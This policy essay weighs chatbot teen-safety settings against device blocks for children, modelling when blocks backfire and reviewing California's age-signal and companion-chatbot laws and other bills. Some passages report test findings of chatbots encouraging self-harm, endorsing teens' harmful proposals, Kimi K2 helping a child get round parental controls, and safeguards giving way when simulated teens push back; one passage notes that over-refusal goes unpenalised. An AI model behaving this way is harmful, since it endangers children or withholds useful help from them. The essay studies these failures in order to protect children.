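ChatGPT's age prediction, links to parents' accounts and alerts work only in ChatGPT. An app that resells the same model gets the safeguards OpenAI trained into the model, but its developer has to add any others. OpenAI gives outside developers written teen-safety policies and a classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, that can apply them, but developers can ignore both.

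Some operators don't want to keep sexual content out. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) describes a growing number of pornographic chatbots, mostly from companies with little investment. Many laws on pornography sites cover these chatbots poorly, because the laws apply when at least a third of a site's material is pornographic, and a chatbot has no stock of material to measure.

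Downloadable models are harder to safeguard because, once one is on a family's computer, there may be no operator to predict the user's age, send an alert or fix a fault. The trained refusals come with the model, but whoever runs it can retrain it to refuse less. Tech Policy Press warns that strict rules for large companies could push children towards these models or foreign services, though nobody has measured how many would switch.

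Protection varies greatly even among well-known products. The Youth AI Safety Institute rates Claude a moderate risk, both of Gemini's versions for young people a high risk, and Grok, Meta AI and AI toys unacceptable. The ratings come from different dates and rely partly on the judgement of the institute's staff, so they are only a rough guide to how the products compare now.

### Who checks the companies' claims

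Critics object that AI companies grade their own safety tests. OpenAI chooses the prompts for its under-18 tests, writes the rules and grades the answers. It reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on self-harm, while the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT had become less likely to name a hotline. Both could be true, because OpenAI measures whether a reply breaks its rules and the institute measured whether it directed the teenager to help. Parents who saw only OpenAI's score would not learn about the drop in hotline referrals.

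The Youth AI Safety Institute isn't entirely independent either. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* discloses that the institute gets some of its money from companies whose products it tests, and OpenAI helps fund Common Sense Media. Earlier in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots, which they later dropped. The institute still gave ChatGPT its worst rating.

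Common Sense Media also campaigns for regulation, which might make it more inclined to find fault. The institute did not measure how consistently its testers scored ChatGPT's replies. Its conclusions would be stronger if another group repeated the tests.

Outside testers can see what a chatbot tells them, but not how it treats real teenagers. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky noted in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI had not disclosed, among other things, how many families had linked their accounts, how often the system failed to send an alert it should have sent, and how well it detected teenagers who were logged out or had given a false age. Only the company has these figures. As it stood in July 2026, the California bill SB 1119 would require yearly independent audits of companion chatbots, but the reports would be confidential.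 Researchers could apply for anonymised data, while parents would have to rely on a summary from the attorney general.

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether model-side safeguards improve children's lives. The tests described here used adults or software in place of children. These tests can measure how often ChatGPT names a hotline, but not whether a teenager calls it or whether the teen settings reduce self-harm or dependence. There is less evidence than for web filters, which have at least been studied in large family surveys and a randomised trial.

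Operators could start to fill this gap themselves. OpenAI introduced its teen settings account by account. If it had randomized the order and surveyed consenting families about how their children were doing, it could have compared teenagers who already had the settings with those still waiting for them.

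## Working out what the two layers do together

A parent who blocks ChatGPT prevents any harm it would have done on that device. But if the child moves to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, the block may leave them worse off. A short calculation shows how much use would have to shift to such chatbots for a block to do more harm than good. The inputs are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

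### When a block backfires

Suppose a group of children all use a guarded service, a chatbot with reasonable safeguards. An unguarded service has few or none. Four numbers describe what happens when parents block the guarded one:

- *m* is the chance that a child on the guarded service comes to serious harm in a year, here 2%.
- *n* is the same chance on an unguarded service, here 20%.
- *e* is the share of blocked children who still reach the guarded service, here 30%.
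- *d* is the share who move to an unguarded service.

The remaining children stop using chatbots. Without the block, the average chance of harm is *m*. With it, the chance is *e* × *m* + *d* × *n*. The block therefore reduces harm only if *e* × *m* + *d* × *n* is less than *m*, which rearranges to

*d* < (1 − *e*) × *m* / *n*.

With these inputs, the limit is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. Among 1,000 children, 20 would come to harm without the block. With the block, 300 would get round it and six of them would come to harm. The block would therefore prevent 14 harms, but 70 children using an unguarded service would cancel that benefit. A block that no child could get round would raise the limit only to 10%.

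The limit depends heavily on how much worse the unguarded service is. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of this by testing 25 chatbots on scripted teenage emergencies. Pediatricians who didn't know which chatbot had replied rated 83.3% of general assistants' responses appropriate, compared with 22.2% of companion chatbots'.

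*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) ran 960 conversations in which software played someone in a suicidal crisis, and counted the chatbots' harmful behaviours, such as encouraging a plan or discouraging professional care. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) was a small test of how often ten chatbots endorsed troubled teenagers' harmful proposals.

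| Test result | Safer chatbots | Companion chatbots | Ratio | Limit on *d* if *e* is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals endorsed (Clark; safer group is therapy bots) | 25% | 58% | 2.3 | 30% |
| Harmful behaviours per conversation (Liao and colleagues) | 5.0 | 15.1 | 3.0 | 23% |
| Responses not rated appropriate (Brewster and colleagues) | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 15% |
| Harmful behaviours per conversation, GPT-5.5 only (Liao and colleagues) | 2.1 | 15.1 | 7.2 | 10% |

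All of these ratios are smaller than the tenfold gap in the example, so 7% may be too pessimistic about blocking. But the tests scored replies, and a child who spends hours a day with a companion chatbot receives many more replies. Parents also can't tell from the type of product which services are guarded. Grok 4.3, a general chatbot, averaged 12.0 harmful behaviours per conversation, the same as the companion app Replika.

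### A seven-year-old and a sixteen-year-old

Parents usually control every device a seven-year-old uses, and few children that age know of another chatbot. A sixteen-year-old has friends with phones and can search for alternatives. The inputs below are guesses that reflect these differences and the rise in evasion with age described earlier.

| | Seven-year-olds | Sixteen-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
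| Chance of harm, guarded service (*m*) | 3% | 2% |
| Chance of harm, unguarded service (*n*) | 20% | 20% |
| Still reach the guarded service (*e*) | 5% | 50% |
| Move to an unguarded service (*d*) | 1% | 15% |
| **Limit on *d*** | **14%** | **5%** |
| Harms per 1,000 without the block | 30 | 20 |
| Harms per 1,000 with the block | 3.5 | 40 |

The block prevents nearly 90% of the harm to the younger children and doubles the harm to the older ones. The result for seven-year-olds is fairly secure, because displacement would have to be 14 times as high to reverse it. The result for sixteen-year-olds depends on the guess that 15% move. If only 3% moved, the block would reduce harms from 20 to 16.

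For a group of mixed ages, 30% is a plausible value for *e*. In a British survey reported by the news site DIGIT, 41% of children said they had tried to get round parental controls, and about half of those found it easy.

### Four policies for 1,000 children

Some children already use an unguarded service before any blocking begins. Suppose 900 of 1,000 children use a guarded mainstream chatbot and 100 use an unguarded one. As before, *m* is 2%, *n* is 20% and *e* is 30%, and 10% of blocked children find an unguarded service that the block misses. Children who lose their unguarded service switch to the mainstream chatbot if it stays open, unless they find another unguarded one.

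The last policy adds teen settings to the mainstream chatbot, which reduce *m* to 1.2%. This is roughly the improvement that Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *SAFE-Teen*, using 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. Giving the models written instructions that the user was a teenager, and on how to protect them, cut the failure rate across 22 safety criteria from 43.3% to 24.9%. This is only a rough guide, because a chatbot can fail a criterion without harming a child.

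*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) argues that anyone judging a restriction must weigh the harm from open access against the harm from restricting it. The example therefore also counts the useful conversations children lose. Each child has 100 useful conversations a year, and teen settings wrongly refuse 5% of those on the mainstream chatbot.

Children who switch to the mainstream chatbot lose half their useful conversations, because it doesn't do everything the old one did. Researchers write in The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) that Character.AI's ban on under-18s also ended playful and creative uses. Some users quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, wanted limits on sexual material without losing comfort and creative support.

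| Policy | On the guarded service | On an unguarded service | On neither | Harms | Useful conversations lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 900 | 100 | 0 | 38 | 0 |
| Block all AI | 270 | 130 | 600 | 31 | 60,000 |
| Block only unguarded services | 960 | 40 | 0 | 27 | 3,000 |
| Block only unguarded services, plus teen settings | 960 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 7,650 |

Blocking all AI reduces harms from 20 to eight among the 100 children who started on an unguarded service. Among the other 900, harms rise from 18 to 23 because 90 of them move somewhere less safe. The policy loses about 9,100 useful conversations for each harm it prevents, compared with about 410 for the narrower block with teen settings.

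If few children move (*d* below about 3.4%), the ranking changes, and blocking all AI prevents the most harm of the four policies. It may therefore be the best choice for young children, who also have less schoolwork that AI could help with.

Teen settings can also backfire, because children may leave a restricted version of a chatbot if it seems inferior, as Tech Policy Press points out. If the settings led 41 of the 960 children on the mainstream chatbot to switch to an unguarded one, the extra harm would cancel the settings' benefit.

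### Why the failure rates can't be multiplied

If a block fails for 30% of children and a chatbot harms 2% of its users, 0.6% of children will get round the block and come to harm, assuming that those who get round it are as likely to be harmed as other users. If they are more likely to be harmed, the figure will be higher.

Suppose instead that the children who evade the block have a 5% chance of harm. Then 15 of the 20 harms expected among 1,000 children without a block would happen to the 300 who evade it, so the block can prevent only the other five.

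Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general formula for two layers of protection:

chance that both fail = (failure rate of A × failure rate of B) + covariance.

The covariance is positive when the cases that defeat one layer also tend to defeat the other. Here the product is 0.6% and the covariance is 0.9%, so both layers fail for 1.5% of children. The break-even limit on *d* also changes, to (*m* − *e* × *h*) / *n*, where *h* is the chance of harm among children who get round the block. In this example, the limit falls from 7% to 2.5%.

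#### Would the same children defeat both?

Some indirect evidence suggests that they would. In *Online Sexual Risk Behaviors in Adolescents*, a study of 349 adolescents, those who sought novelty and made hasty decisions were more likely to take active sexual risks online. *Online Delinquent Behaviors of Adolescents* cites earlier research linking risky and rule-breaking behaviour online. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that children in BMG Research's survey were more likely to see explicit sexual material after getting round an age check.

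Persistence also weakens a chatbot's safeguards. When Mock and colleagues' simulated teenagers pushed back against a refusal, failures involving substance misuse rose by 11.9 percentage points and those involving mental health diagnoses by 11.8. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. When that reasoning included a risk but left out a step the criteria required, the cause was almost always that the teenager had already refused help.

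Better safeguards can weaken this connection. When the teenager declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the teen instructions, but by only 1.6 points with them. The instructions helped much less with mental health diagnoses, where pushback still raised failures by 9.9 points.

Some children who get round a block may be at unusually low risk. A pupil who uses her own laptop because the school filter blocks her research has no particular reason to push a chatbot towards anything dangerous. If most evasion were like this, the covariance could be negative, and multiplying the two layers' failure rates would then overstate how often both fail. No study seems to have measured both behaviours in the same children.

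#### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers have found that safety layers fail together even when people try to keep them separate. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program without discussing it. Each version passed more than 99% of a million tests, but several versions failed the same test much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. In some tests, eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately would make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

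Equipment has the same weakness. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notices from six oil and gas installations. It estimated that 11% to 20% of failures, depending on the equipment, had a cause that affected several components. The industry's handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. If two barriers each fail 1% of the time and 12% of those failures have a shared cause, both will fail together about 13 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

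Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers will fail together one time in ten billion. In the worst case, the layers always fail together, and having ten is no better than having one.

A borrowed phone is an obvious way for a device block and a chatbot's teen settings to fail together. A child who picks up a parent's phone may find no block and a chatbot signed in to an adult's account, with the teen settings off. A wrong birthday on the child's own device could have the same effect if the chatbot's operator relies on the device's age signal.

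Suppose each layer fails for 20% of children, and half of those failures are due to borrowed phones that defeat both. Multiplying the two rates would put the share of children for whom both fail at 4%, but the true share is about 11%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, explains that layers are less likely to fail together if they rely on different signals and technologies. An operator could apply this by adding a second age check that doesn't rely on the device.

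Littlewood and Strigini go further and recommend making each layer strongest against whatever is most likely to get past the other. In the four-policy example, this favours the narrower block, which covers services that have no safeguards and leaves the safeguards to handle conversations on the services still open. They also recommend measuring failures separately for each kind of threat, since an average can hide a threat that neither layer stops.

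### Which layer can see which harm

| Harm | What the device can detect | What the service can detect | Best main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | An adult chatbot opening; nudity in some pictures | Sexual role-play as it develops | Block adult services and use safeguards elsewhere |
| Self-harm | Usually only that a chatbot is open, though monitoring may catch explicit words | The disclosure and the messages before it | Safeguards, with a person who can respond |
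| Emotional dependence | Total hours and late-night use across apps | Signs of attachment within one service | Both |
| Fake nude images | A nude picture arriving or leaving | A request to create one | Safeguards in the image generator |
| Schoolwork | A chatbot opening during a lesson | Whether the pupil wants an explanation or a finished essay | A tutoring mode that pupils can't switch off |

Safeguards have improved most on sexual content. Mock and colleagues' teen instructions reduced failures on romantic and sexual boundaries from 26% to 5%. Self-harm has been harder to address. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, chatbots have become much better at responding to explicit statements about suicide. But in Mock and colleagues' tests, they failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, with or without the instructions. A block can't detect those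 signs either, and although it can prevent a dangerous reply, it also prevents a useful referral.

The two layers complement each other best on emotional dependence. A teenager who divides an evening among three companion chatbots may look like a moderate user to each operator, while the phone records the total time. But the phone doesn't record what the conversations were about, and parents may notice only part of the problem. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares parents' and teenagers' Reddit posts about AI companions. Both groups discussed AI displacing human contact about equally often, but parents mostly described children talking less with their parents, not less with their friends.

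Fake nude images don't fit the break-even model, because the child harmed is usually not the one using the AI. A block on a girl's phone can't stop a classmate from making a fake picture of her on his. A check on her phone may blur the picture if someone sends it to her, but other pupils will still have it.

Controls on a single website may not help much either. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) tracked three sites around the time that the US passed a law against such images and a major site, MrDeepfakes, shut down. In one year, all three recorded more activity than MrDeepfakes had in seven years. The closure may not have caused all of this growth, since activity on one site surged beforehand.

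If a school blocks a guarded chatbot such as ChatGPT to prevent cheating, a pupil may turn to an obscure essay-writing app that responds badly to a disclosure of self-harm. The school should therefore include harms other than cheating in *m* and *n*.

### The numbers nobody has

No one has measured *m* or *n* as a yearly chance of harm per child. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review, describes the closest evidence, a survey of 3,466 American adolescents. Of these, 47.1% reported at least one chatbot-related harm, and 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Younger adolescents reported such encouragement more often. These figures suggest that 2% may be much too low, but they cover all chatbots together, so they can't give separate values for guarded and unguarded services. An error that changed *m* and *n* by the same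 factor would alter the counts of harms but not the break-even rule, which depends only on the ratio between them.

The share of children who move to an unguarded chatbot after a block is also unknown, as is the chance of harm among children who get round a block. Even in software engineering, where researchers can run a program a million times, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe the dependence between failures as hard to assess. No one has established how many useful conversations a child loses to a block, or how many of those losses would be worth accepting to prevent one serious harm.

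A school that can measure only one of these should measure displacement, using the questionnaire described earlier. In the four-policy example, when a school blocks all AI, each extra percentage point of displacement adds two harms per 1,000 children, compared with about 0.4 for each extra point of evasion.

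## Assigning duties to device makers, AI companies, schools and parents

Under the break-even rule, whether a block protects children depends on how safe the chatbots they can still reach are. A law that covers only devices or only chatbots can therefore fail because of the one it leaves out. To assign duties, lawmakers can ask whether each party knows the child's age, whether it can see the harm, how easily it can prevent the harm, and whether it has a reason not to.

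| | Child's age | The harm | Cost of preventing it | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parent** | Knows it | Sees mood and sleep, but rarely the conversation | High, because each family must set up each device | Little, apart from time and arguments |
| **School** | Has it on record | Sees some use on its own devices | Moderate, because one setting covers every pupil | Little, but has reasons to block too much |
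| **Device maker** | Has whatever age someone entered | Can detect apps, hours and some pictures | Low, because one update reaches millions of devices | Offers its own AI and earns money from apps |
| **Operator** | Usually has to guess | Has the whole conversation | Low, but only for its own service | Earns more when people keep using the chatbot |

Nobody does well on all four criteria. The operator has the conversation but may not know that the user is 13, and the parent who does know rarely reads the conversation.

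Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued that the law should usually put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If a million families each needed 20 minutes to turn off a chatbot's memory and notifications, the work would take more than 330,000 hours in total, and families who never did it would stay unprotected. The operator can change the default for every child's account at once. By Calabresi's test, the operator should be responsible for what its chatbot writes. The operator can't control other companies' chatbots, so the device maker is better placed to keep a nine-year-old off all of them, if the parent wants that.

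A party can be assigned a duty it has a reason to neglect, but someone else has to check its work. Reuters found that Meta's internal policies had permitted its chatbot to have "sensual" conversations with minors, according to Tech Policy Press. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* cites a Washington Post report that Meta suppressed research that might have revealed risks to children on its virtual reality products. Both cases are reasons not to rely on a company's own account of its safety, though neither shows how operators in general behave.

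### How the age signal works

California's AB 1043, also called the Digital Age Assurance Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It passes what the parent knows to the company that has the conversation. The state amended it in September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the new text:

1. When an adult sets up a device, the operating system asks for the age or birth date of its main user.
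2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When the user downloads and opens an app, the app's developer must request the range.
4. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal.

For devices that people set up before 2027, the operating system must offer a way to enter an age by July 1, 2027.

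The fourth step matters because American law often protects children only from companies that know they are dealing with a child. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a study of chatbot age checks, explains that the federal privacy law for under-13s applies to services that are aimed at children or have "actual knowledge" of a child's age. A company that runs a general chatbot can therefore be better off not knowing its users' ages. An analysis of AB 1043 for the California Legislature points out that an age signal could give companies that knowledge.

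The app receives an age range, not a name or birth date. Assembly member Buffy Wicks, who sponsored AB 1043, called this a "privacy-first approach" (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Asm. Wicks' Bill to Protect Kids Online Passes Assembly with Bipartisan Support*, 2025). To keep device makers from abusing their position, the law also requires Apple and Google to apply the same rules to their own apps as to everyone else's, and it bars them from using data they collect under the law to compete against other developers.

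The signal does not reach a chatbot that exists only as a website, because the law covers apps. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026) describes an April 2026 version of the amendments that would have created a similar signal for browsers and for websites that must check ages, but the enacted text omits that signal. The law also exempts operating systems that anyone may copy and modify. EFF had campaigned for this exemption and called it a win for open-source developers in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026).

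### An age that nobody checks

Nobody has to verify the age that goes into the device. In an invented example, 1,000 children open a chatbot:

| What the child uses | Children | Range the operator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Their own device, with the right age | 800 | Correct |
| An adult's device | 110 | 18 and over |
| Their own device, set up with an adult's age | 60 | 18 and over |
| A device or website that sends no signal | 30 | None |

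The chatbot would treat 170 of these children (17%) as adults. If the operator also used age prediction and caught half of the 170, the share would fall to 8.5%.

The law only partly encourages a second check. The developer must treat the signal as the main evidence of age unless the developer has "clear and convincing information" that the signal is wrong. A parent's statement of the child's age counts. It is less clear whether a program's estimate or a message in which the child mentions being 13 would count. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, such messages never turned on ChatGPT's teen settings. California's courts may have to decide whether an operator can ignore these messages.

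It will also be hard to hold anyone responsible for a wrong signal. Companies that make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable for one, and the law creates no liability when a child uses someone else's device.

A declared age still has advantages. A parent setting up a tablet for an eight-year-old has little reason to lie, and only has to enter the age once. Apps that ask the child directly get less reliable answers, as the false ages on Australian children's accounts showed. Verification would catch more false ages, but adults would have to prove their age too. An unverified age is probably good enough to choose default settings for a homework chatbot, but too weak to be the only thing keeping a 15-year-old out of a pornographic one.

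### What Adam's Law asks of operators

On September 10, 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, which the legislature named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. The law covers companion chatbots, and its definition depends on whether a system can sustain a social relationship, so it probably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT.

Under the enacted text of SB 1119, an operator can use the age signal or give every user the protections for children. If it can't get a signal, it must use the age check in an existing state law on social media. Few operators of general chatbots are likely to give everyone those protections, because adults would then have children's time limits until the operator actually knew they were adults.

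An operator that bans children must determine users' ages and publish its method for doing so, but most of the other rules don't apply to it. This could encourage operators to ban teenagers. A teenager who passed as an adult would then be using a chatbot with none of the protections described below.

#### Outputs and emergencies

An operator that admits children must take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of output. These include encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, expressing romantic interest, claiming to have feelings, flattering the child excessively and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The chatbot must not discourage a child from confiding in a suitable adult or taking a break, or help a child get round parental controls, which Kimi K2 did in the CAREBench tests.

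The list addresses harms that develop over many messages, but some items will be hard to apply. A lonely teenager may need some comfort before agreeing to call a friend, and the text doesn't specify when comfort starts to encourage reliance.

If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent, easily connect the child to a crisis line, or do both. It may not alert the parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child about any alert. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the law's authors published by the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, describes notice to a parent as a requirement, but the law lets the operator connect the child to a crisis line instead.

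#### Settings that only a parent can change

For every child's account, the operator must start with these defaults:

- The chatbot doesn't carry memories from one conversation to the next, with some exceptions for 16- and 17-year-olds.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session lasts at most one hour.
- Total use of the operator's chatbots is at most two hours a day.

A parent with a linked account can change any of these defaults and can shut off access for a child under 16. Because few parents set anything up, the defaults stay in place when no parent is linked. But a 17-year-old whose parents refuse to link an account can't get more time, however useful the chatbot is.

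The daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a child who uses three companies' chatbots can spend six hours a day on them without exceeding any operator's limit.

#### Audits and lawsuits

Successive versions of the bill weakened the outside checks on operators. CalMatters (2026) keeps summaries of the earlier ones.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Ensure that the chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of the listed harms to minors | None, only specific duties |
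| Audits | Full report to the attorney general | Summary to the attorney general, who can request the full report for cause |
| Public information | Yearly report by the attorney general | Short summary on the operator's own website |
| Families' lawsuits | Punitive damages available | Actual damages, with no mention of punitive damages |

The first audits are due by January 1, 2029, and later ones every two years. A new audit is also required before a major update if the operator's own risk assessment shows a higher risk to children. That assessment therefore determines whether an outsider reviews the update, although the operator has a commercial reason to find no extra risk.

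Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue need no audit until 2032. That delay probably covers most makers of companion apps, which did much worse than general assistants in the tests described earlier. The enacted law also drops the plan to let researchers apply for anonymised data.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. An intentional violation that affected 10,000 children could cost an operator up to $150 million. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue over violations of the rules on outputs, emergencies and default settings, though emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

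California's law doesn't penalize operators whose chatbots refuse too much. It permits age-appropriate information about abuse and bullying but doesn't require it, and operators don't have to measure over-refusal. The Children's Internet Protection Act gave American schools a similar incentive to block too much. California could correct this by requiring audits to report both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals.

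### What remains for schools and parents

Under the Californian system, the most valuable thing a parent can do is enter the child's real age on every device, because the parental controls and the chatbot's protections may both depend on it. This takes about a minute. A parent can also link accounts if the child agrees, and decide whether a young child should have any chatbot. It makes less sense to expect parents to detect a dangerous conversation. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* that parents now have to either block AI or allow it without seeing what their child encounters. Alerts and time limits give parents a middle option, provided the alerts work.

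Schools know their pupils' ages and can test a service before pupils use it. They should choose the services, rerun their tests after updates, unblock anything blocked by mistake and have someone ready to act on a disclosure. They can't inspect a chatbot's training or see what pupils do on their phones at home, so a law shouldn't hold them responsible for either.

### Other ways to divide the work

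Other governments have put the main duty elsewhere:

| Measure | Who has the main duty | What it requires | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHATBOT Act, US Senate | Operator, with a parent's consent | Family accounts under 13, parental consent from 13 to 17 | Committee approval, August 2026 |
| GUARD Act, US Senate | Operator | Age verification, and no AI companions for under-18s | Committee approval, April 2026 |
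| KIDS Act, US House | Operator | Rules on chatbots' behaviour within a wider safety package | House passage, June 2026 |
| Texas and Utah app store laws | App store | Age verification and parental consent for downloads | Texas: blocked by a judge in December 2025; Utah: main duties due from May 2026 |
| New York S 9051 | Operator | No companion chatbots for minors | Passage by the legislature, June 2026 |
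| Australian codes | Every layer | Different duties for devices, stores, networks and operators | In force since March 2026 |

The CHATBOT Act relies most on parents. The version introduced in the U.S. Senate, the *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), would require operators to close existing accounts they know belong to children, unless a parent sets up a family account or, for a teenager, consents. Operators would also be treated as knowing what the circumstances fairly imply, so they couldn't ignore obvious signs. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version by voice vote, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

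That first version applied only to services whose main function is a chatbot, and it excluded educational products. It might therefore not have covered an assistant inside a search engine or social app. A homework tool might also have been exempt, even though a pupil can mention self-harm while using it.

The GUARD Act would bar under-18s from AI companions even if a parent agreed. EFF objects that it provides no appeal for people whose age is misjudged. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, contrasts the bill with the SAFE BOTs Act, which regulates how chatbots behave instead of who may use them. The SAFE BOTs Act is now part of the House package.

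The House passed its children's online safety package by a large margin, but the Senate has different versions of some of the same measures, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Federal bills that don't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. According to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026), New York's bill would allow fines of up to $25,000 per violation but still needed the governor's signature when the article was published.

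The SAFE KIDS Act is a federal proposal closer to Adam's Law. According to the Office of Senator Curtis (2026), operators would use age estimation or a reliable signal and treat unverified users as children. Adults whose age the operator couldn't verify would therefore get the children's version of a chatbot. Under California's law, a child can get the adult version if a signal wrongly identifies them as an adult.

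Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* explains that laws in Texas and Utah require app stores to verify users' ages instead of accepting a declaration. A store can check age once for every app at low cost, but it can't observe a child's conversations, and its check doesn't cover chatbots opened in a browser. Texas has appealed the order blocking its law, so companies need to follow that case.

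The British government has pressed device makers over nude images, saying in December 2025 that it wanted built-in detection to make it impossible for children in the country to take, share or view them. Apple's Communication Safety warns children but doesn't go that far. A device is the right place for this duty because it can check pictures from any app. For chatbots, the government turned to operators, saying in February 2026 that it would bring all of them under its online-safety rules on illegal content.

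Australia's codes come closest to giving each duty to the party best able to carry it out, but they may not cover emotional dependence. Operators face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

#### Blocking a country's access to Grok

Governments can also use a block to make an operator improve its safeguards. Indonesia, Malaysia and then the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026 after people used it to make sexualised fake images of women and children. Within days, X, the social network that offers Grok, restricted the editing of pictures of real people. All three countries had restored access by early February.

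The blocks may have helped, but regulators elsewhere, including Britain's, had opened investigations at about the same time. The threat of a block works only on a company that wants to keep its users in that country. An anonymous website that makes fake nude images has less to lose and can move to another address. A block also cuts off everyone who uses the service lawfully.

### How American courts have used filter evidence

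American courts have compared filters with age checks for more than 20 years. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep the Child Online Protection Act on hold while the case continued. The act required commercial pornography sites to check visitors' ages.

The law burdened speech that adults had a right to see, so the government had to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Justice Kennedy concluded that filters probably would. They didn't make adults identify themselves, and they could block foreign sites that American law couldn't easily reach. He also cited a congressional commission, which had rated filters more effective than age checks. Justice Breyer objected that filters already existed when Congress acted and hadn't solved the problem. He added that they cost money, made mistakes and depended on parents to use them.

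Philip Stark's tests of filters were part of the trial that followed. In 2007 the trial judge found that filters generally blocked about 95% of sexually explicit material and struck down the law. An appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case again in 2009. The 95% figure was generous, since some filters in Stark's tests did far worse. It also measured blocked pages, not what children in filtered homes saw. The Oxford studies examined that a decade later.

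In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Thomas reasoned that the law burdened adults only incidentally, so Texas didn't have to choose the least restrictive method. Showing that filters would be less restrictive was therefore no longer enough to defeat such a law. Justice Kagan, in dissent, would have kept the stricter test and asked whether Texas could protect children equally well while burdening adults less.

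The ruling isn't evidence that filters had failed, since the majority did not need to find that they had. But the justices had clearly noticed how much children's access had changed. At the hearing, Justice Barrett said that in her own experience it was hard to keep up with filtering across so many devices.

*Paxton* may not protect a law that keeps minors off chatbots altogether. It concerned sexual material that the state may keep from children, while most of what a chatbot writes for a 15-year-old is lawful for them to read. The judge who blocked the Texas app store law compared it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door, and he applied the stricter test. If other courts apply that test to chatbot bans, they will again have to ask whether device controls could achieve the same goal. A state could answer that fewer than half of parents use screen-time controls on phones.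 Its opponents could reply that an age signal with protective defaults requires much less work from parents and does not restrict adults.

### What the main groups want

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, would rely mainly on parents and devices. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, proposes a "child flag" that parents could switch on for a child's device account. Sites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block flagged users from that content. Ambrose opposes bans, legal time limits and age checks for all users, arguing that families differ and that bans would cut children off from useful support. ITIF's *Establish a Child Flag System for Age-Restricted Content* (2024) had already proposed the flag for websites.

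An opt-in flag fits the evidence that parents know their children's ages, but not the evidence that many never set up controls. California's version handles this better because it requires the device to prompt parents. Ambrose argues that users like agreeable chatbots, so lawmakers should let parents control flattery through settings. But the Stanford study described earlier suggests that flattery can harm people who enjoy it, and few parents would know the setting existed.

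EFF is more worried about surveillance. The CHATBOT Act would make operators offer parents a full record of a teenager's conversations. EFF warns that these records would attract hackers and could expose a child in a family dispute. The privacy objection is strong, especially for a teenager who asks about sexuality or abuse at home. A legislature can require alerts about imminent danger without giving parents every transcript, as Adam's Law does. EFF would rather have regulators enforce existing privacy and consumer law. That alternative is weaker, because the federal children's privacy law mostly governs data about under-13s and has no rule against a chatbot encouraging a 15-year-old to self-harm.

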